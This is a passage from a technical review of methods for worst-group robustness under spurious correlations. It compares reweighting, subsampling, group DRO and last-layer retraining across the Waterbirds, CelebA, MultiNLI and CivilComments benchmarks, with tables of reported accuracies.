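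A strong L2 penalty lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models and raised their average error, but hardly affected subsampled models. This agrees with Byrd and Lipton, but on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues had to combine the stronger penalty with a learning rate 100 times lower, so those networks may simply have been at an earlier stage of training. The linear classifiers on Waterbirds and the synthetic data show the same benefit without this problem. Even with the strong penalty, a small model was still the best choice on CelebA and the synthetic data.

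### What each method learns from the same data

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues adapted the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues into an example that shows what a classifier learns under each method. Every input has one shortcut feature, one core feature and 1,200 noise features. The shortcut has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, so it predicts the label correctly for 90% of the examples if the labels are equally common. The core feature would misclassify only about one example in 10^11, but the shortcut is faster to learn because its scale is four times as large as the core feature's.

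The difference appears in the first step of gradient descent. If all parameters start at zero, each one moves in proportion to its feature's scale and the feature's correlation with the label. Computing the score multiplies this change by the scale again, so under ordinary training the shortcut contributes 4 × 4 × 0.8 = 12.8 times as much to the score as the core feature. Under group balancing, the shortcut's correlation with the label is zero, so it contributes nothing on average.

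With ordinary training, the classifier relied on the shortcut and used the noise features to memorise the minority examples. In a plot of its predictions, each memorised example lies in a small area with the right label, surrounded by a region with the wrong one. A new minority example has different noise and falls outside these small areas, so the classifier gets it wrong.

With subsampling, the classifier relied on the core feature and did well on every group. Resampling also gave good worst-group accuracy, but only when Youbi Idrissi and colleagues stopped training at the right moment, because accuracy declined with more iterations.

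A likely reason is that resampling draws each minority example nine times as often as each majority example, so the classifier can memorise the minority examples sooner. Their loss is then small, and they have little influence on later training steps. Most of the remaining loss comes from majority examples, for which the shortcut is useful, so the parameters move back towards using it. Subsampling avoids this because it draws every example it keeps equally often.

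The core feature separates the classes without any memorisation, so the theorem of Sagawa and colleagues, which requires a noisy core feature, does not quite cover this case. The obstacle here is that the core feature needs a parameter four times as large as the shortcut does to produce the same score. Sagawa and colleagues had raised, as a question for future work, the possibility that training passes over an accurate classifier because it requires large parameters.

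Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found a similar contrast in deep networks on CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments. They first tuned all settings for worst-group accuracy, then considered only models with a weak L2 penalty and no early stopping. Under this restriction, worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets fell from 78.4% to 66.4% with group resampling, from 73.5% to 64.1% with ordinary training, and only from 78.8% to 77.3% with group subsampling. Since ordinary training also got worse, not all of the loss under resampling is due to fading weights. But resampling's advantage over ordinary training shrank from 4.9 points to 2.3.

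### Fine-tuning with balanced classes

Most developers now start from a pretrained model. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned such models to see how class balancing, which needs no group labels, affects worst-group accuracy. They used ConvNeXt-V2 Base (88 million parameters) for images and BERT Base (109 million) for text. They didn't stop training early, and on CelebA they trained for about three times as many steps as usual.

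On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training under both class resampling and loss reweighting. In a conference summary of the work, LaBonte and colleagues report that the final accuracy on the worst group was no better than without balancing. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the minority group within the rarer class. In CelebA, this group is blond men, each of whom appears about 67 times in 20 epochs under class resampling, compared with about 12 times for each person who isn't blond. Stopping training early at the right point appears to prevent the collapse, but choosing that point normally requires a validation set with group labels.

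Class subsampling avoided the collapse on CelebA and gave the best worst-group accuracy, 74.1%. It keeps all 1,387 blond men and removes only people who aren't blond, a class with plenty of both men and women. This raises the share of blond men in the data from 0.85% to 2.9%.

On Waterbirds, class subsampling lowered worst-group accuracy. The larger class, landbirds, has 3,682 images, of which only 184 show a landbird on water. Cutting this class to 1,113 images, the number of waterbird images, leaves about 56 of the 184 and lowers their share of the data from 3.8% to 2.5%. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that class subsampling can help unless the larger class contains a small minority group. This rule doesn't explain the result on CivilComments, where the larger class, non-toxic comments, has more than 90,000 examples in each group. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy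 of 51.2% with class subsampling there, compared with 61.3% for ordinary training.

LaBonte and colleagues propose mixture balancing to combine the strengths of subsampling and resampling. The method first discards examples of the larger class at random until the classes reach a chosen ratio, such as 2:1, then resamples so that each class makes up half of an average batch. It therefore keeps more of the larger class than subsampling does and repeats the smaller class less than resampling alone does. On Waterbirds, a ratio of 2:1 keeps 2,226 landbirds, about 111 of them on water, and draws each waterbird twice as often as each landbird, compared with 3.3 times as often under resampling alone.

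The 2:1 mixture reached 81.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 79.9% for resampling. On CivilComments, a 3:1 mixture did best, with 77.6%. On CelebA, mixture balancing reduced the collapse but didn't match subsampling. Discarding examples was essential to the gain. When LaBonte and colleagues kept the full dataset and only changed the sampling probabilities to reach the same ratio, the results were worse. All these figures are averages over three runs, so the 1.2-point difference on Waterbirds is weak evidence. CelebA results are also noisy because the test set contains only 180 blond men, so a single photograph changes accuracy on that group by more than half a point. The 10.5-point gap between the best subsampled and reweighted CelebA models of Sagawa and colleagues amounts to about 19 photographs.

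### Larger pretrained models

LaBonte and colleagues also varied model size, from 3.4 million to 109 million parameters. With a suitable form of class balancing, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gain was up to 12 points among models that fit all their training data and up to 40 points among those that didn't. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable form of it, increasing model size either made no difference to worst-group accuracy or lowered it, most severely on CivilComments.

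The two experiments differ in several ways, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that size hurts under reweighting. Sagawa and colleagues balanced groups rather than classes, and their CelebA networks had no pretraining. When they used subsampling instead of reweighting, larger models did better, as they did for LaBonte and colleagues. The type of network also matters. On CelebA, class balancing raised the worst-group accuracy of ResNets of every size, but larger ResNets didn't improve more than smaller ones, whereas larger ConvNeXt-V2 models did.

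*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, a later study by several of the same authors, uses ResNet-50 and BERT Base. These models are no larger than the earlier ones, so the study doesn't show whether the collapse occurs at a larger scale.

Evidence on models with billions of parameters is only indirect. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. These models match images to text descriptions and can classify hair colour without training on CelebA. Larger models tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA, with a rank correlation of 0.48, but they often differ in other ways, including their training data. In 26 comparisons where only the size of the image network changed, the larger model did worse on CelebA's worst group 16 times,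 and the average change was −0.56 points. On UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts, the average change was −4.22 points, although accuracy rose in almost as many comparisons as it fell.

Increasing a model's size alone therefore doesn't reliably stop it from using shortcuts. But Sarridis and colleagues did no fine-tuning or balancing, so their results don't show whether weights would lose their effect in models of this size. The largest model in any of the balancing experiments above has 109 million parameters, and it is not known whether the collapse occurs in much larger ones.

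### How well the maximum-margin argument fits

The argument that reweighting loses its effect because training approaches the maximum-margin classifier best fits the Waterbirds experiment of Sagawa and colleagues. They trained a linear classifier on fixed features, with almost no L2 penalty, until the solver converged. Under these conditions, reweighted and ordinary training should in theory end with nearly the same classifier if the model can fit all the data. The large models' worst-group errors were indeed close, at 42.4% or more with reweighting and about 44% without it, while subsampling gave much lower errors.

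Deep networks show the same general pattern. The effect of reweighting fades in long training, though an L2 penalty preserves some of it, but the effect of group subsampling lasts. Byrd and Lipton also observed the fading with the Adam optimizer, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The timing of the collapse is harder to reconcile with the theory. LaBonte and colleagues trained on CelebA until the training loss was about 0.001, which corresponds to a margin of about 6.9 if all examples have the same margin. Class balancing gives blond people 5.7 times the weight of others, which corresponds to an extra margin of log 5.7, or 1.7. By this rough calculation, the weights should still have increased the margins of blond people by about a quarter when training ended, yet the benefit for the worst group had already disappeared. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to the few blond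 men, which is a more plausible cause of such an early collapse than convergence to the maximum-margin classifier.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* examined that convergence directly by keeping the features of a trained network fixed and fitting only the final linear layer, using gradient descent without an explicit penalty. These conditions are close to the theorem's, but the classifier approached the maximum-margin solution extremely slowly, and its smallest margin was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the different groups.

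## Benchmark comparisons of balancing with specialised robust methods

Developers who have group labels can use them for simple balancing or for a method designed to improve performance on the worst-performing group, such as group DRO. Most comparisons of the two use the same four datasets. The results depend on how strong the shortcut is in each dataset and how thoroughly the researchers tuned each method.

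### The four benchmarks

The table is calculated from the group counts that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues list. Its last two columns give the highest accuracy possible from guessing, first with no information about the input and then with only the value of the shortcut.

| | Training examples | Smallest group | Kept by group subsampling | Best guess, no information | Best guess, shortcut only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
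| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 | 224 | 76.8% | 95.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 | 5,548 | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 | 9,126 | 33.4% | 38.1% |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 12,731 | 50,924 | 88.7% | 88.7% |

Waterbirds is the only one of the four with artificial images. Sagawa and colleagues counted seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and every other species as a landbird, and used oceans, lakes and forests as backgrounds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues report the same four counts but appear to have swapped the names of the birds and the names of the backgrounds, so their group of 56 is landbirds on water. Some images have the wrong bird label, so small differences between accurate methods mean little.

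In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, half of each type of bird appears on each background. The validation set has about 140 waterbirds on land among its 1,199 images, while a random validation set of that size would have about 14. Sagawa and colleagues chose this design to get stable comparisons, but they warn that tuning would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set, which is what most developers have.

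In CivilComments, the usual shortcut label records whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or black. Of the comments that do, 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. In MultiNLI, the three labels are equally common, and only 7.1% of the sentence pairs contain one of the negation words.

The shortcuts therefore differ greatly in how much they help a classifier. The background alone correctly predicts the type of bird in 95% of Waterbirds images, but in MultiNLI, negation improves the accuracy of a blind guess by less than five points. In CelebA and CivilComments, the best guess is the common label regardless of the shortcut's value, so the shortcut helps only when combined with other evidence.

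In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measure the link between shortcut and label on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (each determines the other). Waterbirds scores 0.67, CelebA 0.11, MultiNLI 0.04 and CivilComments 0.02. They classify only Waterbirds and CelebA as cases of spurious correlation, and regard the other two mainly as datasets in which some attributes or labels are rare.

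### How group DRO moves its weights

Balancing minimises the plain average of the group losses L_g. Group DRO minimises the largest of them:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ).

This is the same as minimising the sum of q_g·L_g(θ) over the groups, where the weights q_g are non-negative, add up to 1 and are chosen to make the sum as large as possible. The sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss.

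Switching all the weight at every step can make training unstable, so the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues moves it gradually. Each step picks a group g at random, with equal probability for every group, draws an example from it and computes the loss ℓ. It then updates the group's weight,

q_g ← q_g·exp(η·ℓ),

and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. Finally, it changes the model's parameters by an ordinary gradient step multiplied by q_g. The constant η controls how fast the weights move.

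Suppose four groups start with equal weights, η is 0.01, and the loss stays at 2 for blond men and 0.2 for the other groups. Blond men have 67% of the weight after 100 draws from each group, and 92% after 200. In real training, their loss would fall as their weight grew, which would slow the shift.

If η is zero, the weights stay fixed and the algorithm is group resampling with a smaller step size. Comparing the two methods therefore tests whether adjusting the weights during training helps. The adjustment adds little time, as Sagawa and colleagues report that the time per epoch is within 5% of that for ordinary training.

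They also constructed a case with two data points and a non-convex loss in which no fixed weights can achieve the same result. The lowest achievable loss on the worse of the two points is 0.6, but minimising any weighted average of the losses gives a solution with a loss of 1.0 on one of them. The example proves that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common in neural networks.

### Why group DRO needed strong regularisation

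If the model fits every training example almost perfectly, group DRO's weights barely change, because all the losses are near zero and the update factor exp(η·ℓ) is near 1. A model with zero loss on every training example is optimal for both ordinary training and group DRO, even if it does badly on new examples from the rare group.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried two ways to keep the model from fitting every training example. They either raised the L2 penalty to 1,000 times its usual strength on CelebA and 10,000 times on Waterbirds, or stopped training after one epoch for images and three for text. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

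| | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ordinary | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the models could not fit all the training data. Ordinary training classified only 35.7% of its worst training group correctly, while group DRO classified 97.5% of its worst group correctly. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of this advantage carried over to new images. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty didn't help, but early stopping did.

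Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does no better than ordinary training without strong regularisation. Their Waterbirds figures don't quite fit this, since group DRO was 16.9 points ahead with standard settings. The choice of baseline can also exaggerate a gain. With early stopping, group DRO leads ordinary training on Waterbirds by 79 points, but it leads the best of the three ordinary models by 26.

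Small groups overfit more even under a strong penalty. On Waterbirds, group DRO's accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test data for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the group's size. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,498, so the small group has to reach a lower training loss. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. It would have no effect on balancing, because adding constants to an average doesn't change which model minimises it.

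Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with balancing, searching over the same L2 penalties for each method and choosing the best stopping point. Group resampling reached 88.0% on Waterbirds, 83.3% on CelebA and 64.8% on MultiNLI, while group DRO reached 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%. But the group DRO search included the correction for group size. Without it, the highest figure they report for group DRO on Waterbirds is 86.0%, lower than the figure for resampling. The uncorrected models had a narrower search, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but the correction may account for much of group DRO's lead on Waterbirds.

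### Seven methods with equal tuning

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues gave seven methods the same amount of tuning. For every method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings five times each, for a total of 7,000 training runs. They chose the combination and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
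|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class resampling | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Class subsampling | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Group resampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

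Only the last three methods use group labels in training, and group DRO has the highest average of the three. Its lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group DRO and group resampling both average 81.3%, and group subsampling averages 82.2%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found statistically significant differences among these three methods only on MultiNLI.

They attribute the exception to negation being a mild shortcut. Few pairs contain it, so the classifier must learn other features anyway, and removing the shortcut helps too little to outweigh the harm from balancing. Subsampling discards more than 95% of the data, and they argue that resampling has a similar effect when training stops early. Group DRO can be less drastic, shifting weight between groups only as far as the losses require.

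Discarded data is a plausible explanation for the subsampling result but less so for the resampling result. The best resampled model stopped training after two epochs and would have trained on about 64% of the largest group (entailments without negation), whereas subsampling keeps 2.3% of that group. The two methods still had nearly the same accuracy, so missing data is unlikely to explain both results.

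Excessive weights may also explain why group DRO beats group balancing on MultiNLI. Group balancing raises the share of pairs with negation from 7.1% to 50% and gives each entailment with negation 22.6 times its usual weight. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues also suspected that resampling overemphasised the rare group. Kamiran and Calders' independence weights would break the link between negation and the label while giving the same pairs only 3.2 times their usual weight and leaving negation as rare as before. Neither comparison included these weights, so it remains unclear whether group DRO's advantage comes from changing the weights during training or just from avoiding extreme ones.

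### How the ranking changes under other conditions

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues then repeated the selection under two less favourable conditions. In the first, they allowed only a weak L2 penalty and no early stopping, as described earlier. In the second, they assumed the validation set had no group labels and chose the model with the highest average accuracy. The table subtracts the losses they report from the averages above and also lists the training time.

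| Method | Best selection | Weak regularisation | No group labels in validation | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 64.1% | 57.9% | 39 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 64.2% | 54.4% | 74 |
| Class resampling | 76.2% | 69.7% | 63.1% | 39 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6% | 61.1% | 45.2% | 19 |
| Group resampling | 78.4% | 66.4% | 61.2% | 33 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 77.3% | 68.4% | 5 |
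| Group DRO | 80.5% | 70.2% | 65.6% | 39 |

Group subsampling ranks first under both conditions. With weak regularisation, group DRO loses 10.3 points, nearly as many as group resampling. One would expect this, since the two methods differ only in whether the weights change during training.

Every method loses between 10.4 and 24.4 points when the validation set has no group labels. These losses are larger than any difference among the three methods that use group labels under the best model selection. A developer with few group labels may therefore gain more by using them to choose a model than by training on them.

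An epoch of subsampling also takes about an eighth as long as an epoch of group DRO, because it covers fewer examples. Whether this reduces total training depends on the dataset. The best subsampled CelebA model processed about 45,000 images before training stopped, compared with 2.5 million for group DRO. On Waterbirds, the best subsampled model processed about 39,000 images (175 passes over its 224 images), compared with about 29,000 for group DRO.

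### A larger comparison

Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, four of them medical. For each method, they tried 16 random settings and reran the best one with three random seeds. The table shows worst-group accuracy on five of the datasets when group labels were available in both training and validation.

| | Ordinary training | Group resampling | Loss reweighting | Group DRO | Best other method |
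|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 77.7% | 86.9% | 78.6% | 91.0% (DFR) |
| CelebA | 62.6% | 87.4% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 90.4% (DFR) |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% | 72.3% | 68.8% | 76.0% | 73.3% (LISA) |
| CivilComments | 63.7% | 73.3% | 72.5% | 70.6% | 73.7% (LISA) |
| MetaShift | 82.6% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.9% (MMD) |

MetaShift consists of photographs of cats and dogs, with indoor or outdoor backgrounds as the shortcut. LISA trains on blends of examples, and MMD trains the network to produce similar internal features for different groups. DFR is a form of balancing applied only to the last layer. Excluding DFR, the largest gain over the better of the two plain balancing methods is 3.7 points, by group DRO on MultiNLI, and no other gain exceeds 1.8 points.

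Even these margins may be too large. Yang and colleagues selected the models in this part of the study by test-set accuracy, to estimate the best that each method could achieve. The last column shows the highest figure from more than a dozen methods, so it could be further inflated by chance.

The results for Waterbirds also show how much tuning can affect a comparison. Group resampling and loss reweighting optimise the same objective, yet their accuracies differ by 9.2 points. The reported variation between random seeds is only about one point, but all three seeds use the best of the 16 settings tried, so that figure leaves out the variation due to the search itself. For image networks, the search varied the learning rate and batch size but not the L2 penalty, on which weighting methods often depend.

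Without group labels, resampling and reweighting can only balance the classes. In this setting, class resampling averaged 64.3% over the 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for ordinary training and 60.1% for Just Train Twice. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had found the same ranking on their four datasets. Methods that guess the groups should therefore at least outperform class resampling, which needs no guesses.

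Yang and colleagues also found that when group labels are unavailable, selecting models by accuracy on the worst class works better than selecting by average accuracy. On average, worst-group accuracy was 2.4 points below the best possible choice with the first rule and 10.2 points below it with the second. Some of the large losses that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues measured therefore come from the selection rule and not only from the missing labels.

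Methods that raise worst-group accuracy can lower precision, which worst-group accuracy doesn't measure. On CelebA, the lowest precision for any class fell from 76.4% with ordinary training to 63.6% with group resampling and 61.5% with group DRO. That class is almost certainly blond, which would mean that more than a third of the people the group-resampled model labels blond are not. On Waterbirds, however, group resampling raised the lowest precision from 60.7% to 72.1%, so the trade-off that Yang and colleagues describe as fundamental doesn't appear on every dataset.

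### What makes a comparison fair

Group DRO's lead over ordinary training varies much more across the three comparisons than its lead over balancing. The table gives these leads in percentage points for Sagawa and colleagues (2019), Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2021) and Yang and colleagues (2023).

| | Over ordinary training, 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | Over group resampling, 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
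| Waterbirds | 27.7 | 1.6 | 9.5 | 3.4 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 7.2 | 26.4 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| MultiNLI | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.9 | 8.4 | 3.7 |
| CivilComments | – | 8.6 | 6.9 | – | −2.1 | −2.7 |

On the two image datasets, the lead over ordinary training varies mainly because the performance of the ordinary models differs. Tuned ordinary training reached 63.7% on Waterbirds in 2019, 85.5% in 2021 and 69.1% in 2023. Batch size may be one reason. All seven of the best Waterbirds settings in the 2021 study used batches of two or four images, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used 128 and Yang and colleagues used between 64 and 128. This is only a guess, because Youbi Idrissi and colleagues didn't test batch size separately.

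The ordinary model's accuracy is therefore a useful check on any new result. If a paper reports 60% on Waterbirds for ordinary training and 85% for its own method, the method has only matched a carefully tuned ordinary model trained without group labels. Even within the 2021 search, the five best settings for ordinary training ranged from 79.4% to 85.6%, so a smaller search could easily have missed the top figure. The group-label methods varied by only 1.1 to 2.2 points, so light tuning hurts ordinary training more and makes these methods look better by comparison.

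The initial weights matter at least as much. Yang and colleagues trained the same vision transformer architecture from several sets of pretrained weights. With ordinary training, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranged from 39.6% to 82.7%, depending on the data and method of pretraining. A new method can therefore beat an old baseline just because it starts from newer pretrained weights.

All these differences affect a comparison that copies its figures from earlier papers. DFR has a worst-group accuracy of 85.4% on MetaShift in the study by Yang and colleagues but 72.8% in *SAGE*. MetaShift is a procedure for building datasets, so the two papers may not have used the same images. For Just Train Twice on CelebA, the figures are 70.0% in the 2023 study, 75.6% in the 2021 study and 81.1% in *SAGE*.

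A fair test of a method that uses group labels needs its own balanced baselines, trained from the same initial weights, with the same number of tuning trials and the same rule for choosing a model. The baselines should include subsampling and either resampling or reweighting, since no form of balancing is best on every dataset. Tuning should cover the L2 penalty and the stopping point. Repeating the whole tuning search, not just the training run with the best setting, would show how much of the difference between methods is due to luck.

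For a fair comparison, the methods should also have the same labelled examples. In the study by Yang and colleagues, DFR refits the model's last layer on a group-balanced part of the validation set, while the other methods use the validation set only to choose settings. The Waterbirds validation set contains more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set, so some of DFR's lead on Waterbirds may come from the extra images.

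## Experiments that retrain only the last layer on balanced data

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR) in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, after finding that networks often learn the core feature but give it too little weight. DFR trains a network in the ordinary way, then retrains only its last layer on a small, balanced held-out dataset. Despite this limited change, it had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA in the comparison by Yang and colleagues.

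### How deep feature reweighting works

An image classifier such as ResNet-50 has two parts. Most of its layers turn a photograph into a list of 2,048 numbers, called features. The last layer is a linear classifier that turns these features into a score for each label. DFR fits the two parts on different data:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the training data, without balancing or group labels.
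2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others, so that the features no longer change.
3. From held-out data, take every example of the smallest group and an equal number of random examples from each other group.
4. Compute the features of these examples and fit a new last layer to them with logistic regression.

In the benchmarks, the held-out data come from the validation set. CelebA's validation set contains 182 blond men, so a balanced subset has 728 images, less than half a percent as many as the training set. The balanced subset for Waterbirds has 532. To use more of the data, Kirichenko and colleagues fit the layer ten times on different random subsets and average the parameters. Since there are fewer images than features, they add a penalty on the absolute size of the parameters, which allows the classifier to drop irrelevant features. They tune only the strength of this penalty.

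Retraining on held-out data works considerably better than reusing the training data, probably because the network has already fitted its training examples, including the rare ones, so training the new layer on their features changes it little.

### Evidence that ordinary training learns the core feature

Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds that differ in how often the background matches the bird. They tested each network on the usual images, which combine a bird with a background, and on images of birds against a plain grey background.

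| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any birds on the wrong background did worse than chance on its worst group, but it classified birds on a grey background almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. It had learned features that distinguish the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions. On Waterbirds, the score for an image is close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so retraining the last layer can reduce the background's contribution while keeping the bird's.

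These networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned to recognise birds there. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by applying DFR to a pretrained ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% after training on Waterbirds. The figures were 94.0% and 94.3% for ConvNeXt Large, a larger network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird types. Waterbirds is therefore a poor test of what a network learns from biased data, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using it as the main measure of feature learning.

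The Dominoes datasets give better evidence, because the networks had no pretraining. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half, which is the shortcut, and a picture in its bottom half, which is the core feature. The picture is a 7 or a 9 in one dataset, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the third. When the top digit matched the label in every training image, all the networks scored 0% on the worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to the frozen features, using balanced data. The regression recovered the core feature with high accuracy for the 7s and 9s and for the clothes, but not for the vehicles. When the top digit did not match the label in 1% of the training images, the regression came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three datasets.

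### Results on the standard benchmarks

The table compares DFR with ordinary training and with group DRO. Kirichenko and colleagues took the group DRO figures from earlier papers.

| | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
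| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR roughly matches group DRO with far fewer group labels, except on MultiNLI, where it is three points behind. It also lowers average accuracy by about four to five points on three of the datasets, as usually happens when a method removes a shortcut that is right for most examples.

Kirichenko and colleagues respond to the objection that DFR also fits parameters to validation data. They argue that nearly all methods in this field need group labels for tuning, and that anyone who has such labels should also use them to improve the model. That is sensible advice for developers, but it doesn't make the comparison with those methods fair.

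### Whether robust training improves the features

If ordinary training already produces good features, group DRO and group balancing might work because they train a better last layer. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by training networks with several methods and then applying DFR to each. Any difference that remains between the networks after their last layers are retrained on balanced data should come from the features.

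On Waterbirds, DFR raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinarily trained model from 68.8% to 91.1%, while that of a group DRO model went from 90.6% to 90%. Across six image and text datasets, once DFR had replaced the last layer, training with group DRO or with reweighting by group or class beat ordinary training by at most one or two points. DFR also did not improve the best group DRO models, except on a satellite image dataset where the held-out images were more recent than the training images. The last layer that group DRO had learned was apparently already close to optimal.

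The same comparison helps explain why reweighted models get worse when trained for a long time. On datasets where worst-group accuracy fell sharply over time, DFR raised fully trained models to about the level of models stopped early. The learned representation still contained the core feature, and the damage was mostly in the last layer. Results for the L2 penalty were similar. On CelebA, networks trained without one had the lowest worst-group accuracy before DFR, about five points below the best, but the highest afterwards.

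The choice of network and pretraining mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and those with higher average accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy after DFR. ConvNeXt Large reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA with ordinary training followed by DFR. If a new training method learns better features, it should therefore outperform ordinary training after both networks' last layers are retrained on balanced data. This test is stricter than comparing the networks as trained.

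### Retraining with balanced classes only

DFR still needs group labels for the held-out data. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, replaced group balancing with class balancing. Averaged over the four benchmarks, this version reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% without any balancing.

| | Class-balanced training of the whole network | Class-balanced last layer | DFR |
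|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.9% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | 67.2% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.4% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI | 69.2% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

Results vary widely around the 94% average. On Waterbirds, the validation set already has balanced backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. On MultiNLI, the classes are already equal, and retraining the last layer lowers worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, class balancing raises the share of blond men in the held-out data from 0.9% to only 3.0%, compared with 25% in DFR, and the result is 13.3 points below DFR's. CivilComments is the only dataset where class balancing comes close to DFR without help from balance already present in the data.

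LaBonte and colleagues also split the training data at random, trained a network on one part and retrained its last layer on the other with balanced classes. This "free lunch", as they called it, raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17% over class-balanced training on all the data, without extra examples or labels. Both parts had the same group imbalance, so the researchers had no explanation for the gain.

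### An explanation that failed

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* first tried to explain the gain through neural collapse. When a network trains for very long, the features of all examples with the same label can contract to their average. In CelebA, women dominate the average for blond people, so a last layer fitted to the collapsed features might misclassify new blond men. Held-out examples do not collapse, because the network hasn't trained on them. Retraining on them might therefore produce the maximum-margin classifier, which under some conditions is the best classifier for the worst group.

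To test the first step, the researchers measured how widely features vary within each label relative to the distance between the label averages. Under neural collapse, this ratio falls towards zero. Calculating it exactly for ResNet-50 would need about 150 gigabytes of memory, so they estimated it from random projections, which takes a few megabytes. The ratio fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. The training and held-out values were within a factor of ten of each other.

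The second step also failed, because the retrained layer converges to the maximum-margin solution so slowly that it had not reached it after ten times the usual number of steps.

### Group balance as the explanation

The researchers then varied the group balance by removing examples so that the minority groups were between 5% and 100% of the size of the majority groups. They set this ratio separately for the training data and the held-out data, and kept the total amount of data the same. The ordinary models in the comparison also trained on the held-out examples.

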